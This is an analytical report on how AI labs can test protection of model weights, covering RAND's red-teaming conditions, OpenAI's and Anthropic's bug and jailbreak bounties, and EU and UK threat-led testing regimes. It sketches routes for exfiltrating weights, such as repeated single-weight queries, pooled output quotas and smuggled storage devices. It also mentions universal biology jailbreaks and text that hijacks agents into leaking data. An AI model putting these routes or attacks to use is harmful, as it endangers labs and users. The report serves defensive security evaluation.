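RAND doesn't say whose credentials the team should get, but it gives a senior member of the research team as an example of an insider in its definition of OC3. Giving the team a junior finance account would therefore be a poor test. The imaginary lab might provide three logins, one for an office worker, one for an engineer who maintains the API's machines, and one for a researcher who can use the weight store. It also matters how many accounts the team may use together. SL3 requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, so a team with one engineer's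 login can test whether a single insider can get around that rule, whereas two logins would let it simulate insiders conspiring.

Giving a red team valid credentials only partly simulates a real insider. An employee also knows which colleague approves requests without reading them, and his coworkers trust him because they have known him for years. A team with credentials alone will probably underestimate the insider threat, unless the lab also lets it contact staff and interview someone who knows how the office works.

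To show it met the condition, the lab would need to state which roles the credentials represented and what those roles could access. It should also say whether the accounts were monitored normally, because the attack is easier than a real insider's if the accounts are exempt from alerts and harder if the defenders know about them.

### Expanded access on request

Under RAND's fifth and broadest condition, the team can get any access or information it requests if this "enables testing a different part of the system". This prevents a single strong defence from ending the test.

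Suppose the imaginary lab's red team has spent three weeks on the gateway between the office network and the weight store, and can't get through. In a routine test, the team would report that the gateway held, and the lab would learn nothing about the defenses behind it. Under RAND's condition, the team can ask the lab to put it on the other side and continue from there. The lab then finds out whether anything else would have stopped an attacker who got through the gateway. The team can also test each of SL3's two independent security layers without first breaking the other.

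The attacker's advantage here is the occasional lucky break, such as a zero-day in the gateway's software. In his interview, Nevo described an exercise that simulates such breaks by giving the red team something like three cards, each of which lets it declare that it has overcome a difficult system. A card costs the lab nothing, whereas a real zero-day might take a skilled researcher months to find, and a red team might not want to use one up on a single client.

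The natural evidence is a log of the testers' requests and the lab's answers. A refusal doesn't necessarily mean the lab failed the condition, since RAND's wording covers only requests that open up another part of the system. Still, every refusal marks something that went untested. An empty log is hard to interpret, because the team may have had everything it needed from the start, or it may never have been told it could ask.

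### Attention to the weights and their authentication

RAND's last condition is that the team pay special attention to the interface through which people use the weights, and to the authentication system that controls who can use them. This focuses the team on what a thief would want. Routine testers typically cover everything in scope and rank their findings by general severity, so their report on the imaginary lab could contain 40 findings about the website and the expenses system and none about the weight store.

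The interface deserves the attention because SL3 already forbids ordinary read access to the weights. Authorised users have to go through software that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three forms of it. Each gives the testers something different to check:

- The lab can offer a fixed set of functions that its security team has reviewed. The testers then look for harmless-looking functions that become dangerous with repetition. RAND's example is code that returns one chosen weight, which someone could run again and again until he had them all.
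- Researchers can run their own code on the weights if the system limits how much output leaves. RAND mentions a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, against models of 1 TB or more, so one person would need more than 80 years to take the whole file. The testers check whether the quota really counts everything that leaves, and whether several people can combine theirs.
- Researchers can work freely with the weights on an isolated network. In that case the testers try to get storage devices in and out of the room, and look for any connection that should not be there.

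The authentication system matters because even a perfect interface gives no protection if the wrong person can log in. RAND's experts gave three of the four ways of attacking an access-control system a score of 2 for OC3 attackers, which means a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success. These attacks are harder than bribery, but a lab can't ignore them.

A lab could convince an outsider that it meets this condition without revealing any findings. It would need to state that the weight interface and its authentication were in scope, that the team's goal was to obtain the weights, and roughly how much of the effort went into these systems.

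### Three fictional engagements

Three example tests of an imaginary lab make the conditions easier to judge. In the first, a famous security firm tests the lab for two weeks, starting from the internet with no inside information. It finds six flaws in the API and never reaches the weight store. In the second, the lab's own red team of eight works for six months with all the code, several employee logins and permission to ask for anything. In the third, a strong outside team works for three months with a generous budget, the design and code, and employee logins, but the contract excludes the weight store because the lab fears an outage.

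| Condition | Two weeks, black-box, famous firm | Six months, internal team, full access | Three months, external white-box, no weight store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite external team | External, but unclear whether elite | Fails, because the team is internal | Met |
| Substantial funding | Fails | Met | Met |
| Access to design and code | Fails | Met | Met |
| Employee credentials | Fails | Met | Met |
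| Expanded access on request | Fails | Met | Fails, because the most important request is ruled out in advance |
| Attention to the weights and authentication | Fails | Met, if the weights were the goal | Fails |

The two-week test fails five conditions, and perhaps all six if the famous firm sent its less experienced staff. RAND gives no figure for funding, so judging that condition takes some interpretation, but a two-week test is hard to describe as a simulation of a syndicate that can work for months. The test could still serve as the external review for SL2 if the firm is accredited and the scope was reasonable.

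The internal exercise fails only one condition, independence, and is probably the most useful of the three to the lab. Eight people for six months is 48 person-months, about the size of a full OC3 operation, and the team doesn't have to spend the first weeks learning how everything works. However, an outsider has only the lab's word that the team was good and that nobody discouraged them from embarrassing a senior colleague. RAND accepts that a lab can sometimes reach a goal by other means, but that would be hard to argue here because the team isn't independent. The lab could fix this fairly cheaply by hiring outside experts to lead the next exercise, with the internal team helping them.

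The external white-box test fails two conditions, so it would rank second if we simply counted conditions. I would rank it lower as support for a claim about weight security, because nobody has tested the last step between an intruder and the weights.

The worry about an outage is reasonable, but the lab could have built a replica of the weight store with the same access controls, put in a worthless file the same size as the weights, and let the team try to steal that file.

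### The risk of letting outsiders in

Someone at the lab might object that advanced red-teaming creates the danger it is meant to detect. Ten strangers get the plans of the defences and several working logins, which makes their laptops worth stealing. Nevo's illustration about trusted employees also applies to them. If the lab is 98 per cent sure that each of the ten is loyal, and their loyalties are independent, the chance that at least one betrays it is about 18 per cent.

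Hurel and colleagues give this worry some support. They held three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, and rated how much each type of outside access contributes to different risks. They rated direct read access to a model's internals "high" for theft. They rated access to the computing infrastructure that runs the model only "medium" for theft, but "high" for stolen credentials and for access that continues after it should have ended. They describe infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

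The paper stresses that its ratings are indicative, and they concern people who evaluate models, so applying them to infrastructure red teams is an extrapolation. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get. But the paper's real cases support the concern. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to take large volumes of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce systems. The chatbot attack didn't require anyone at the supplier to be dishonest, so vetting testers would address only part of the problem.

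Hurel and colleagues argue for controls that match the particular risk, and against blanket restrictions. Several of their controls would suit a red team:

- The lab vets the testers and checks their firm's own security before giving them access.
- The testers log in with hardware keys, and their credentials expire automatically.
- Sensitive material stays in an environment from which nobody can export it.
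- The contract requires the firm to report breaches and destroy the lab's data afterwards.
- Someone checks for dormant accounts when the work ends.

Some of these controls can make the exercise less realistic. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing sessions, for example, but if the lab's defenders can read the logs, they will know where the attack is coming from. The lab can restrict the logs to a few people who run the exercise. Short access windows also conflict with a test that lasts for months, so the lab would have to renew access in stages. Staged renewal fits RAND's rule that nobody at an SL3 lab should have persistent access to sensitive systems.

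RAND's benchmark also calls for giving outside testers almost anything they ask for, which is in tension with its limits on third-party access. At SL3, no third-party service has access to the weights, and at SL4, third parties never get access to the weights or to the protected servers around them. A lab can meet both requirements if the testers attack the interface and try to steal a worthless file instead of the weights. RAND says only that "a team" should do the SL4 exercise that starts inside the protected servers, so the lab could use its own staff there or give outsiders a replica.

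The testing firm also counts as a supplier. Under SL3, any supplier whose staff could access sensitive material must have security commensurate with the lab's own. A red-team firm that holds the design and code would therefore need to protect them about as well as the lab does, which probably rules out some talented small teams unless they work entirely on the lab's machines. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government programmes for vetting personnel, which could also help with vetting testers.

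With these precautions, the extra risk seems acceptable. The 18 per cent would matter most if each tester could read the weights, but none of them needs to. SL3 already allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, so ten vetted testers with temporary access and a worthless target add fairly little risk. Their final report may be the most dangerous thing they produce, because it describes a working route to the weights. The lab should protect the report accordingly until that route is closed.

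### Whether testers should start outside

Another objection is that white-box tests are unrealistic. Most criminals don't have the lab's source code or a researcher's login, and getting them may be the hardest part of the attack. If a red team starts with both and reaches the weight store in three weeks, the lab could reasonably say that a real syndicate would have taken much longer or failed.

The objection doesn't apply to insiders, because they start inside and SL3 is supposed to stop them. For outside attackers, Nevo says in the interview Rodriguez and Harris published that the privileges stand in for resources the red team lacks. The lab gave the team a login because it thought a capable attacker could get one, so it can't then dismiss the team's success by saying an attacker wouldn't have had the login.

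This is convincing if someone decided in advance what each privilege represents. Nevo's cards work because there are only three. RAND's condition on expanded access has no such limit, and a team with enough privileges will defeat any system. If the imaginary lab's testers asked for full administrator rights over the weight store and then copied the weights, they would have simulated an insider far more powerful than most of those SL3 is meant to stop. They might still learn something about whether the monitoring detected them, but their success would be weak evidence that the lab falls short of SL3.

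The lab and the testers could deal with this by agreeing on two kinds of access before they start. The first represents what an OC3 attacker could plausibly obtain, and Nevo's rule applies to it in full. The second only moves the team past an obstacle to examine what is behind it, and the report says where this happened. A success that depended on the second kind shows that the inner defence is weak, but not whether an OC3 attacker could have reached it.

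A lab that wants to know how hard the first step is can also begin with a few weeks of black-box testing and hand over the code and credentials afterwards. This would take extra time, but the lab would learn whether its defenders notice an intruder who is still learning its systems. If the team fails, the white-box stage is more informative, because testers who couldn't reach the weights with the code and a login probably wouldn't have done better without them. A failed black-box test doesn't show what the same testers could have done with a little help.

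## What bug bounties can and cannot show

A bug bounty is a black-box test with no end date that anyone can join. The lab pays for flaws rather than time, so it can attract many more people than it could hire, but it never learns how many searched and found nothing. RAND's benchmarks include a bounty from SL2 up, but how much one shows an outsider depends on what its rules let people attack and how much a skilled person could earn by trying.

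### From report to payment

In October 2026, the security company Parameter found a serious flaw in ChatGPT. An attacker could share a link to a conversation and, if another signed-in user opened it, read that user's private chats and act from their account. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), Parameter reported the flaw through OpenAI's bounty programme on 18 October, and OpenAI reproduced it. On 21 October OpenAI raised the flaw's severity grade, and from 26 October the web versions of ChatGPT blocked the attack. Parameter published its findings on 28 October. OpenAI paid it $5,000.

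A bounty has a scope, as a penetration test does, and usually limits how far a researcher may go. Parameter tested the flaw only between accounts that it controlled. OpenAI's older rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties, require a researcher who comes across someone else's data to stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy of the data.

In many countries, entering a computer system without permission is a crime even if the intruder means well. Companies therefore offer researchers *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules. But Anthropic reserves the right to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. OpenAI has also promised not to pursue researchers who comply with its policy, but HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that the company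 would not commit to defending or indemnifying them against legal action by a third party. This matters because a lab's products run on other companies' software and servers, and the lab can't waive those companies' rights.

The company that pays for a report also grades its severity, and the grade largely determines the payment. OpenAI's older rules start from Bugcrowd's standard scale, which runs from P1 for the most serious flaws to P5 for informative reports that earn nothing. OpenAI can then change the grade at its sole discretion, though it promises a detailed explanation if it lowers one. It raised Parameter's flaw from P2 to P1.

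A valid report doesn't always earn money. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if its staff can reproduce the problem from the report. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single reward. These rules are a sensible way to avoid paying twice for one repair, but they give researchers a reason to submit the first flaw they can prove instead of spending another month investigating it.

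Bounty rules also restrict publication. Anthropic asks researchers to tell nobody about a flaw until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. OpenAI's older rules had a similar restriction, with a target of 90 days from the report. Both companies have a reason for this, since attackers can exploit a published flaw that still works. But as a result, the public mostly hears about flaws that a lab has agreed to let people describe, so a lack of published flaws is weak evidence that a product has few.

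Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, to security issues that outside parties report in its systems, and it publishes the records. This could help outsiders a little, because they don't have to rely on whichever findings a researcher chose to write up, although OpenAI still decides what becomes a record.

### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

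OpenAI's and Anthropic's security bounties are broadly similar. The OpenAI column combines the payments OpenAI announced in November 2026, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, its older Bugcrowd rules, and exclusions TechTarget reported when the programme opened in 2023. The Anthropic column follows Anthropic's HackerOne rules of 7 May 2026.

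| Term | OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Anthropic Bug Bounty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Security flaws in OpenAI's products, with ChatGPT, Codex and the API Platform among the core ones | Flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, divided into core and non-core |
| Top payout | $100,000 base for an exceptional flaw, or about $172,000 with bonuses | No maximum in the rules, which give only a figure of $100 for some minor cases |
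| Who may take part | The public, through Bugcrowd | The public, through HackerOne, except people on sanctions lists or in countries under US sanctions |
| Excluded attacks | Social engineering and the use of stolen or leaked credentials (2023 terms) | Social engineering, physical intrusion, compromises involving an insider, account takeovers, denial of service, dependency hijacking |
| Excluded model issues | Jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations (older terms) | Jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations |
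| Publication | After OpenAI authorises it, with a target of 90 days (older terms) | After Anthropic confirms in writing, with no deadline |

Anthropic used to run a separate vulnerability disclosure programme, which SL2 also calls for. It covered all of the company's internet-facing systems and had much the same exclusions. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed it to new reports and sent everyone to the bounty, which also has a form for direct submissions. Outsiders who find a flaw still have somewhere to report it and rules to rely on, so the change shouldn't count against Anthropic at SL2. OpenAI likewise has a general disclosure policy that refers researchers to its bounty for the detailed rules.

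OpenAI pays extra for flaws in recently launched features, while Anthropic treats betas and research previews as non-core for their first month, which presumably means lower rewards. Anthropic's rule avoids paying full price for problems its engineers are about to fix anyway, but OpenAI's encourages people to examine the code that has had the least testing. During that first month, OpenAI's bounty is therefore likely to provide better evidence of whether a new feature is safe to use.

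Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic warned in its rules that it expected to close many new reports of ways around this step as duplicates, because it was already working on a broad fix. A researcher could therefore find a real, unfixed flaw and earn nothing, and a count of paid reports would leave that flaw out.

### What OpenAI pays for a serious flaw

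OpenAI launched its bounty with rewards of $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and a maximum of $20,000. In March 2025 it raised the maximum to $100,000. For a few weeks it also doubled the range for one class of access-control flaw, to between $400 and $13,000. The scheme it announced on 2 November 2026 keeps the $100,000 base, raises the rewards below it, and adds bonuses that multiply each other.

Punto Informatico's highest example is an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, which has a base payment of $100,000. If the flaw is in a recent feature, OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30, which gives $130,000. A high-quality report adds a factor of 1.15, which brings the payment to $149,500. The researcher in the example also belongs to a high tier of OpenAI's new loyalty programme, which raises the total to $171,925. That is 1.15 times $149,500, so the loyalty factor must be 1.15.

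A second example confirms that the bonuses compound. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. OpenAI's reward for it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The new base for a critical flaw in a core product goes up to $30,000, and $30,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 is $51,577.50. Adding the percentages instead would give $48,000. Most of the increase comes from the base, which is 4.6 times the old reward. The bonuses multiply that by another 1.7.

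OpenAI describes both examples as illustrative, so they don't show that anyone has received such a sum. A newcomer with no loyalty bonus would get at most $149,500 under the same factors, and less for a flaw in an older feature. Still, the bonuses encourage researchers to return to the same products year after year. Those who do learn how the products fit together, which brings them a little closer to the patient attacker RAND has in mind at SL3.

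Two days before the announcement, the developer Simon Willison (2026) had complained that Parameter's $5,000 was "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". In the coverage by Help Net Security and Clubic, OpenAI's stated aim for the new scheme is to encourage independent researchers and reward useful reports, and the company does not present it as a reply to Willison. In practice, though, OpenAI has conceded his point, because Parameter's flaw closely resembles the one-click account takeover in the company's example, for which it now considers a base reward of up to $30,000 reasonable.

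Parameter may also benefit directly. OpenAI said it would pay the difference for any award from the previous 30 days that would have been higher under the new ranges, counting the base and the loyalty bonus. Parameter had reported the flaw 15 days before the announcement. If OpenAI gives the flaw the full base for a critical finding, the extra payment would be $25,000 before any loyalty bonus. If it considers the flaw exceptional, the extra payment could be much larger. Punto Informatico's example of an exceptional flaw is one that exposes users' messages. OpenAI decides whether a flaw is critical or exceptional, and that decision can be worth $70,000 to a researcher.

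The case gives ChatGPT users decent evidence that the bounty works. Outsiders found a complicated flaw that OpenAI's own testing had missed, and the company blocked the attack within eight days. The makers of the software component central to the flaw also changed its default settings, which protects other products that use it. The case provides no evidence about whether someone could steal OpenAI's model weights, because the attack gave access to customers' accounts and chats.

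### Why bounties exclude insiders, deception and break-ins

Anthropic's bug bounty does not reward compromises that involve an insider, social engineering (tricking staff into giving something away) or physical intrusion. Any responsible company would exclude these attacks from an open invitation, so their exclusion is not a sign of a weak bounty, even though SL3 testing has to cover insiders and buildings.

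Suppose the imaginary lab offered $50,000 to anyone who got into its server room. A guard who found a stranger there at night couldn't tell a researcher from a burglar, and somebody might get hurt. A hired team can attempt the same break-in fairly safely, because the lab knows who the testers are and when they will come, and the testers can carry a letter with a number for the guard to call.

A bounty for deceiving the lab's staff would have a similar problem of scale. Hundreds of strangers might send them fake messages every week, and a real criminal who got caught could claim to be taking part in the bounty. The staff would also have no chance to consent. Anthropic forbids researchers to deceive its employees, contractors or representatives in this way, so a researcher who does risks losing safe harbour.

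Rewards for insider attacks would be even worse, because the lab would be offering its employees money to betray it. An engineer could leave a hole in the access controls, tell a friend where it was and split the reward. Even without such fraud, the lab would be paying strangers to ask its staff for their passwords.

Anthropic's bounty also excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker tampers with the outside software packages that a company's code relies on. The exclusion is reasonable, because a real test might require a researcher to plant harmful code where other companies would also pick it up. But attacks through suppliers are among the routes to the model weights that Anthropic considered for ASL-3, so the bounty leaves one more of those routes untested.

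Even with all these exclusions removed, a bug bounty would not be an advanced red-team exercise. Under Anthropic's rules, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to show that it exists, and they may not download or keep any data. Suppose a researcher finds a way onto one of the imaginary lab's API machines. She reports it and stops there, as the rules require. The lab fixes the machine and pays her, but nobody learns whether she could have reached the weight store, which a red team would go on to test.

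The bounty also doesn't test whether the lab's monitoring would catch a real attacker, because the researchers identify themselves. Anthropic requires them to create accounts with a HackerOne email address and to label their requests with their HackerOne name. This helps the company separate honest research from attacks and protects the researcher if there is a dispute.

Bounty researchers also get little of what RAND asks a lab to give its red team, so even an excellent bounty would leave most of RAND's six conditions unmet. Anyone can sign up, so the lab doesn't know whether the people searching are elite, and it pays them only after they succeed. It doesn't give them employee credentials or expand their access on request. Anthropic's bounty covers repositories on GitHub, so researchers can read some of its code, but code that a company shares there is unlikely to be the code that guards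 its weights.

A lab could change the format by inviting ten proven researchers, giving them the design documents and three employee logins, and offering a large prize for stealing a dummy file from a replica of the weight store. This would follow Nevo's advice to make a red team's pay depend partly on success. If the lab also paid the researchers for their time and granted their requests for access, the exercise could meet all six conditions. It would then be a red-team exercise with a bonus, and the lab would do better to call it that than a bug bounty.

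### Rewards for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude jailbreaks from their security bounties because, as OpenAI once explained, a jailbreak is usually not a discrete bug that an engineer can fix directly, and addressing it often takes substantial research. OpenAI therefore asked people to report such problems through a separate form, without payment. Anthropic has an email address for the same purpose.

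The argument that jailbreaks can't be fixed like individual bugs is strong for ordinary jailbreaks. If someone uses a made-up story to get a chatbot to be rude, there is no faulty line of code to repair, and thousands of other stories would work as well. The argument is weaker for universal jailbreaks on a narrow and dangerous subject, because a lab can retrain a filter against a known technique in hours, as Anthropic did in its own experiments. OpenAI seems to have accepted this distinction, since it now pays for universal jailbreaks in biology and for few other jailbreaks.

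OpenAI's bounty terms have become more generous over time. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's biology and chemistry questions from a fresh conversation without setting off the company's moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. The larger reward fits the greater danger of a universal jailbreak.

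In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty for a later model, GPT-5.5, into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Smaller awards for partial success remain at the company's discretion. After 27 July only GPT-5.6 was in scope. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The security bounty requires no such application.

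Labs have good reasons to be careful about who takes part and what they publish. Until the lab blocks it, a universal jailbreak in biology could help someone make a weapon, and the test questions are also sensitive. Requiring applications also lets the lab turn away people who only want the forbidden answers. But selecting participants by affiliation and experience may exclude skilled amateurs, who have often done well at jailbreaking.

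Secrecy also makes the programme nearly useless as public evidence. OpenAI's invitation doesn't give the number of participants, the hours they spent or the jailbreaks they found, though OpenAI could publish these figures for each model without revealing any technique. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had won and it wanted more people to try, or because people had won and it wanted them to find more jailbreaks. Anthropic's public challenge for its Constitutional Classifiers gave outsiders much more evidence.

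In March 2026, OpenAI launched a third programme, the public Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that are not ordinary security flaws. OpenAI (2026) lists the hijacking of AI agents first. Researchers can report text that takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of model answers that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and of other flaws that expose company secrets. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too.

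The maximum reward under OpenAI's safety programme is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. That seems low compared with the security bounty, where a report of a web flaw that lets an attacker read a user's private data can have a base reward of $30,000. A report of an attack that gets the same data by hijacking the user's agent might earn a quarter of that. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

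Of these programmes, the safety bounty is probably the most relevant to weight security, because a weakness in customers' agents may well exist in the agents that work inside the lab too. An older provision in OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules concerned weights directly. It allowed rewards "in some very limited cases" for academic research on the disclosure of model weights, which researchers were to submit as papers. Work on extracting weights through the API would fit this provision, although OpenAI promised no particular sum.

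### What an unclaimed reward is worth as evidence

Suppose the imaginary lab adds its weight store to the scope of its bounty and offers $100,000 for proof that an outsider can reach it. A year passes and nobody claims the money. This could mean that the weight store is very secure, that no one capable of breaking in tried, or that someone broke in and kept quiet.

We can estimate how likely it is that capable people tried by comparing the reward with what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a specialist could earn $20,000 a month in other work, and finding a route to the weights would take three months, with no guarantee of success. She would give up $60,000, so with a reward of $100,000 she would need a 60 per cent chance of finding something before anyone else does just to break even. With all of OpenAI's bonuses, the reward is $171,925 and she would need a 35 per cent chance. At the $5,000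 that Parameter received, she would earn less than she could elsewhere even if success were certain.

These numbers are invented, and some people search for flaws because they enjoy it or want recognition. But the numbers suggest that a bounty mostly attracts work on flaws that take days or weeks to find. An unclaimed reward is therefore decent evidence that a system has no flaws within the scope that can be found that quickly, but weak evidence about flaws that an OC3 team could find in several months. A salaried red team can spend three months on an approach that finds nothing.

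A lab may also have to compete with people who would buy a flaw in order to use it. RAND's attacker grades give a rough idea of what they could afford. An OC2 attacker has up to $10,000 for a whole operation, which could have beaten the $6,500 OpenAI offered for a one-click account takeover under its earlier scale. OpenAI's new base of up to $30,000 is three times the OC2 budget, before any bonuses. An OC3 operation can cost up to $1 million, so a criminal syndicate could double OpenAI's highest advertised payment and still have most of its budget left. On price alone, a well-funded bounty can compete with the attackers of SL2 but not with those of SL3.

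The lab doesn't have to match the highest bid. Many researchers would never sell to criminals, and those who might would need to find a buyer they trusted and accept the legal risk. The bounty offers lawful money and, eventually, permission to publish. Parameter's findings have probably brought the company attention worth more than $5,000. Higher rewards mainly affect people who haven't decided whether to look for flaws, or whose finding is valuable enough to tempt them to sell it.

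An attacker who finds a flaw and intends to use it will not report it for a reward, so a bounty can help only if an honest researcher finds the same flaw first. This may happen fairly often in a widely used product like ChatGPT, where many people look at the same pages. It is less likely in the internal systems around the model weights, which outsiders can hardly see.

A company's total bounty spending doesn't reveal much about this either. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid $17 million in bounties in 2025, but its bounties also cover browsers, phones and many other products. A large total can come from a generous programme or from software with many flaws.

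### Reports written by AI

A convincing bug report used to take some effort to write. A language model can now produce one in seconds, even for a flaw that doesn't exist, but a person still has to check it. According to Clubic, curl, an open-source project whose software many programs use to transfer data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving more and more unreliable reports, many of them generated with AI.

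This can quickly ruin a programme. Suppose the imaginary lab gets 20 reports a week, five of them real, and each takes two hours to check. The lab spends eight hours checking reports for every real flaw it finds. Then AI tools raise the number to 200 reports a week, ten of them real. The lab now finds twice as many flaws but spends 40 hours checking reports for each one, and a serious report may wait for weeks behind worthless ones. The delay would matter in a case like Parameter's, where users remained exposed until OpenAI had read the report and blocked the attack.

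Anthropic requires researchers to validate every vulnerability themselves and include a working demonstration, and it may close false or theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI. Its older disclosure programme had the same rule. The rule doesn't forbid AI, so a researcher whose model finds a real flaw can still collect the reward if she proves that it works.

OpenAI offers a 15 per cent bonus for high-quality reports. Help Net Security reports that the company wants reliable demonstrations because they help engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker can exploit it. Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly present the new scheme as a response to AI-written reports. Larger rewards could well attract more AI-written reports, since someone who can generate a thousand for almost nothing needs only one to succeed.

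Curl stopped paying for bug reports, while the two labs kept paying but asked for proof. The labs' approach is probably better for companies that can afford enough staff to read the reports. Staff still have to check the proof, because a model can also produce a demonstration that looks right but fails when run. However, running a demonstration is usually quicker than working out whether a vague description could be true.

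Good AI reports may change bounties more than bad ones do. OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to find vulnerabilities, reproduce them and test the fixes, in an effort called Defense Factory. If such tools remove the easier flaws before release, outside researchers will have fewer to report, and those will tend to be harder to find. A lab whose paid reports fell by half might then have a safer product, or its best researchers might have lost interest, or it might have fallen behind on reviewing reports. An outsider would need to know how many reports the lab confirmed at each severity grade, and how long it took to start reviewing them, to tell which had happened.

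## How other standards define a demanding test

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for advanced red-teaming but sets no minimum test length, interval between tests or minimum experience for testers. EU financial law has figures for all three. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Under its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, all but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, for example with scans, code reviews or penetration tests. Firms whose failure could harm the wider financial system must also carry out threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. DORA, like RAND's benchmark, describes this testing as "advanced".

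A threat-led penetration test is a red-team exercise on live systems, based on intelligence about the adversaries the firm really faces. The EU wanted it to go further than a conventional penetration test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the technical standard that fills in DORA's details, explains that a conventional test often examines a single system in isolation, so it doesn't show whether a determined attacker could get through the whole organisation, including its people and procedures.

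The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework for "threat intelligence-based ethical red-teaming" that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks publish as guidance. They revised it in February 2025 to match the technical standard (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). Only DORA and the standard are legally binding, and ECB (2025) notes in a guide for large banks that they take precedence over TIBER-EU. The United Kingdom has had a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014.

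### From the first notice to the live attack

When a national authority notifies a large bank that it must run a threat-led test, the bank has three months to submit a project plan and a code name, and six months to submit a scope document approved by its management body. The authority must then approve the scope too. It also checks the testers' qualifications before the bank may sign a contract with them.

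The bank appoints a small *control team* from its staff to run the exercise. The *blue team*, the people who defend its networks every day, must not know that a test is coming. Apart from the control team, only the management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority may know. The European Commission reasons that defenders who expected a test would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result.

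CBEST has the same rule. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends choosing senior people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, plus usually one expert for each system under test. Senior people are a practical choice because, if the blue team catches an intruder and starts to shut down systems, somebody who knows about the test has to hear of it in time and have the authority to intervene.

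Next, an outside firm gathers intelligence about the bank. This takes about four weeks under the EU method and about ten under CBEST. The firm looks for what a real attacker could find, such as leaked passwords, outdated software, information for sale on criminal markets and ways into the buildings. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack the bank and proposes scenarios based on them.

The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios. The firm's intelligence report has to cover attacks that interrupt a service, attacks that corrupt data and attacks that expose confidential information. One of the selected scenarios may involve a threat that nobody has yet seen in practice. This option would be useful to an AI lab that wanted to simulate an attack by an AI agent before any criminal group is known to have used one that way.

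The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and CBEST suggests about 14. The testers work on the bank's live systems and try to reach agreed objectives called *flags*, such as gaining the ability to approve payments or read a protected database. The testers report at least weekly to the control team and the authority's test managers, while the blue team knows nothing about the attack.

Testers who get stuck can receive a *leg-up*, which is information or access that gets them past the obstacle. The test plan must list possible leg-ups, and the final report must list those used. If the blue team discovers the test, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers and the blue team may work together openly for part of the exercise, and this time still counts toward the 12 weeks.

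### Reports, repairs and the attestation

Once the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The remaining steps have deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | What it has to contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers' report | 4 weeks after the attack | Flags reached and missed, routes that worked and failed, leg-ups, flaws and their causes |
| Blue team's report | 10 weeks after the attack | Which steps of the attack the defenders detected, with the matching log entries |
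| Replay of the attack | 10 weeks after the attack | Testers and defenders go through each side's actions together |
| Summary and remediation plan | 8 weeks after the authority accepts both reports | The cause of each problem, the planned repair, who is responsible, and the risk of leaving it alone |

The blue team's report is probably the most useful document in this list for judging a defence, and RAND's six conditions don't require anything similar. A red team can report that it moved from an office laptop to a protected server in nine days, but only the defenders' logs show whether someone dismissed an alert on the second day.

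The authority then issues an attestation that gives the dates of the test, the functions in scope, any of those functions the testers didn't test, how many days the attack lasted and whether the bank used its own staff as testers. The attestation doesn't have to list the flags the testers reached. DORA's text on EUR-Lex provides for an attestation that "the test was performed in accordance with the requirements", mainly so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test.

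A bank can therefore receive an attestation even if its testers reached every flag, and it should, because the attestation is evidence that a serious test took place and that an authority monitored it. If an AI lab announced that it had received one, the public would learn how demanding the test was, but not whether the lab had kept the attackers out.

Unlike DORA, CBEST has no fixed three-year cycle. The regulators request a test as part of their supervision or after an incident, or a firm asks for one itself. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the average length of the whole project at 9 to 12 months. CBEST also requires both the intelligence firm and the testing firm to be accredited and to employ people with specific certificates.

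The British guide also covers cheating. Testing firms are supposed to tell the regulator if they suspect that a client has left vulnerable systems out of scope, warned its defenders, altered a report or pressed the testers for a favourable result. Clients have to report testers who manipulate the process or send underqualified staff. The imaginary lab's red team would have nobody to report cheating to unless its contract named someone.

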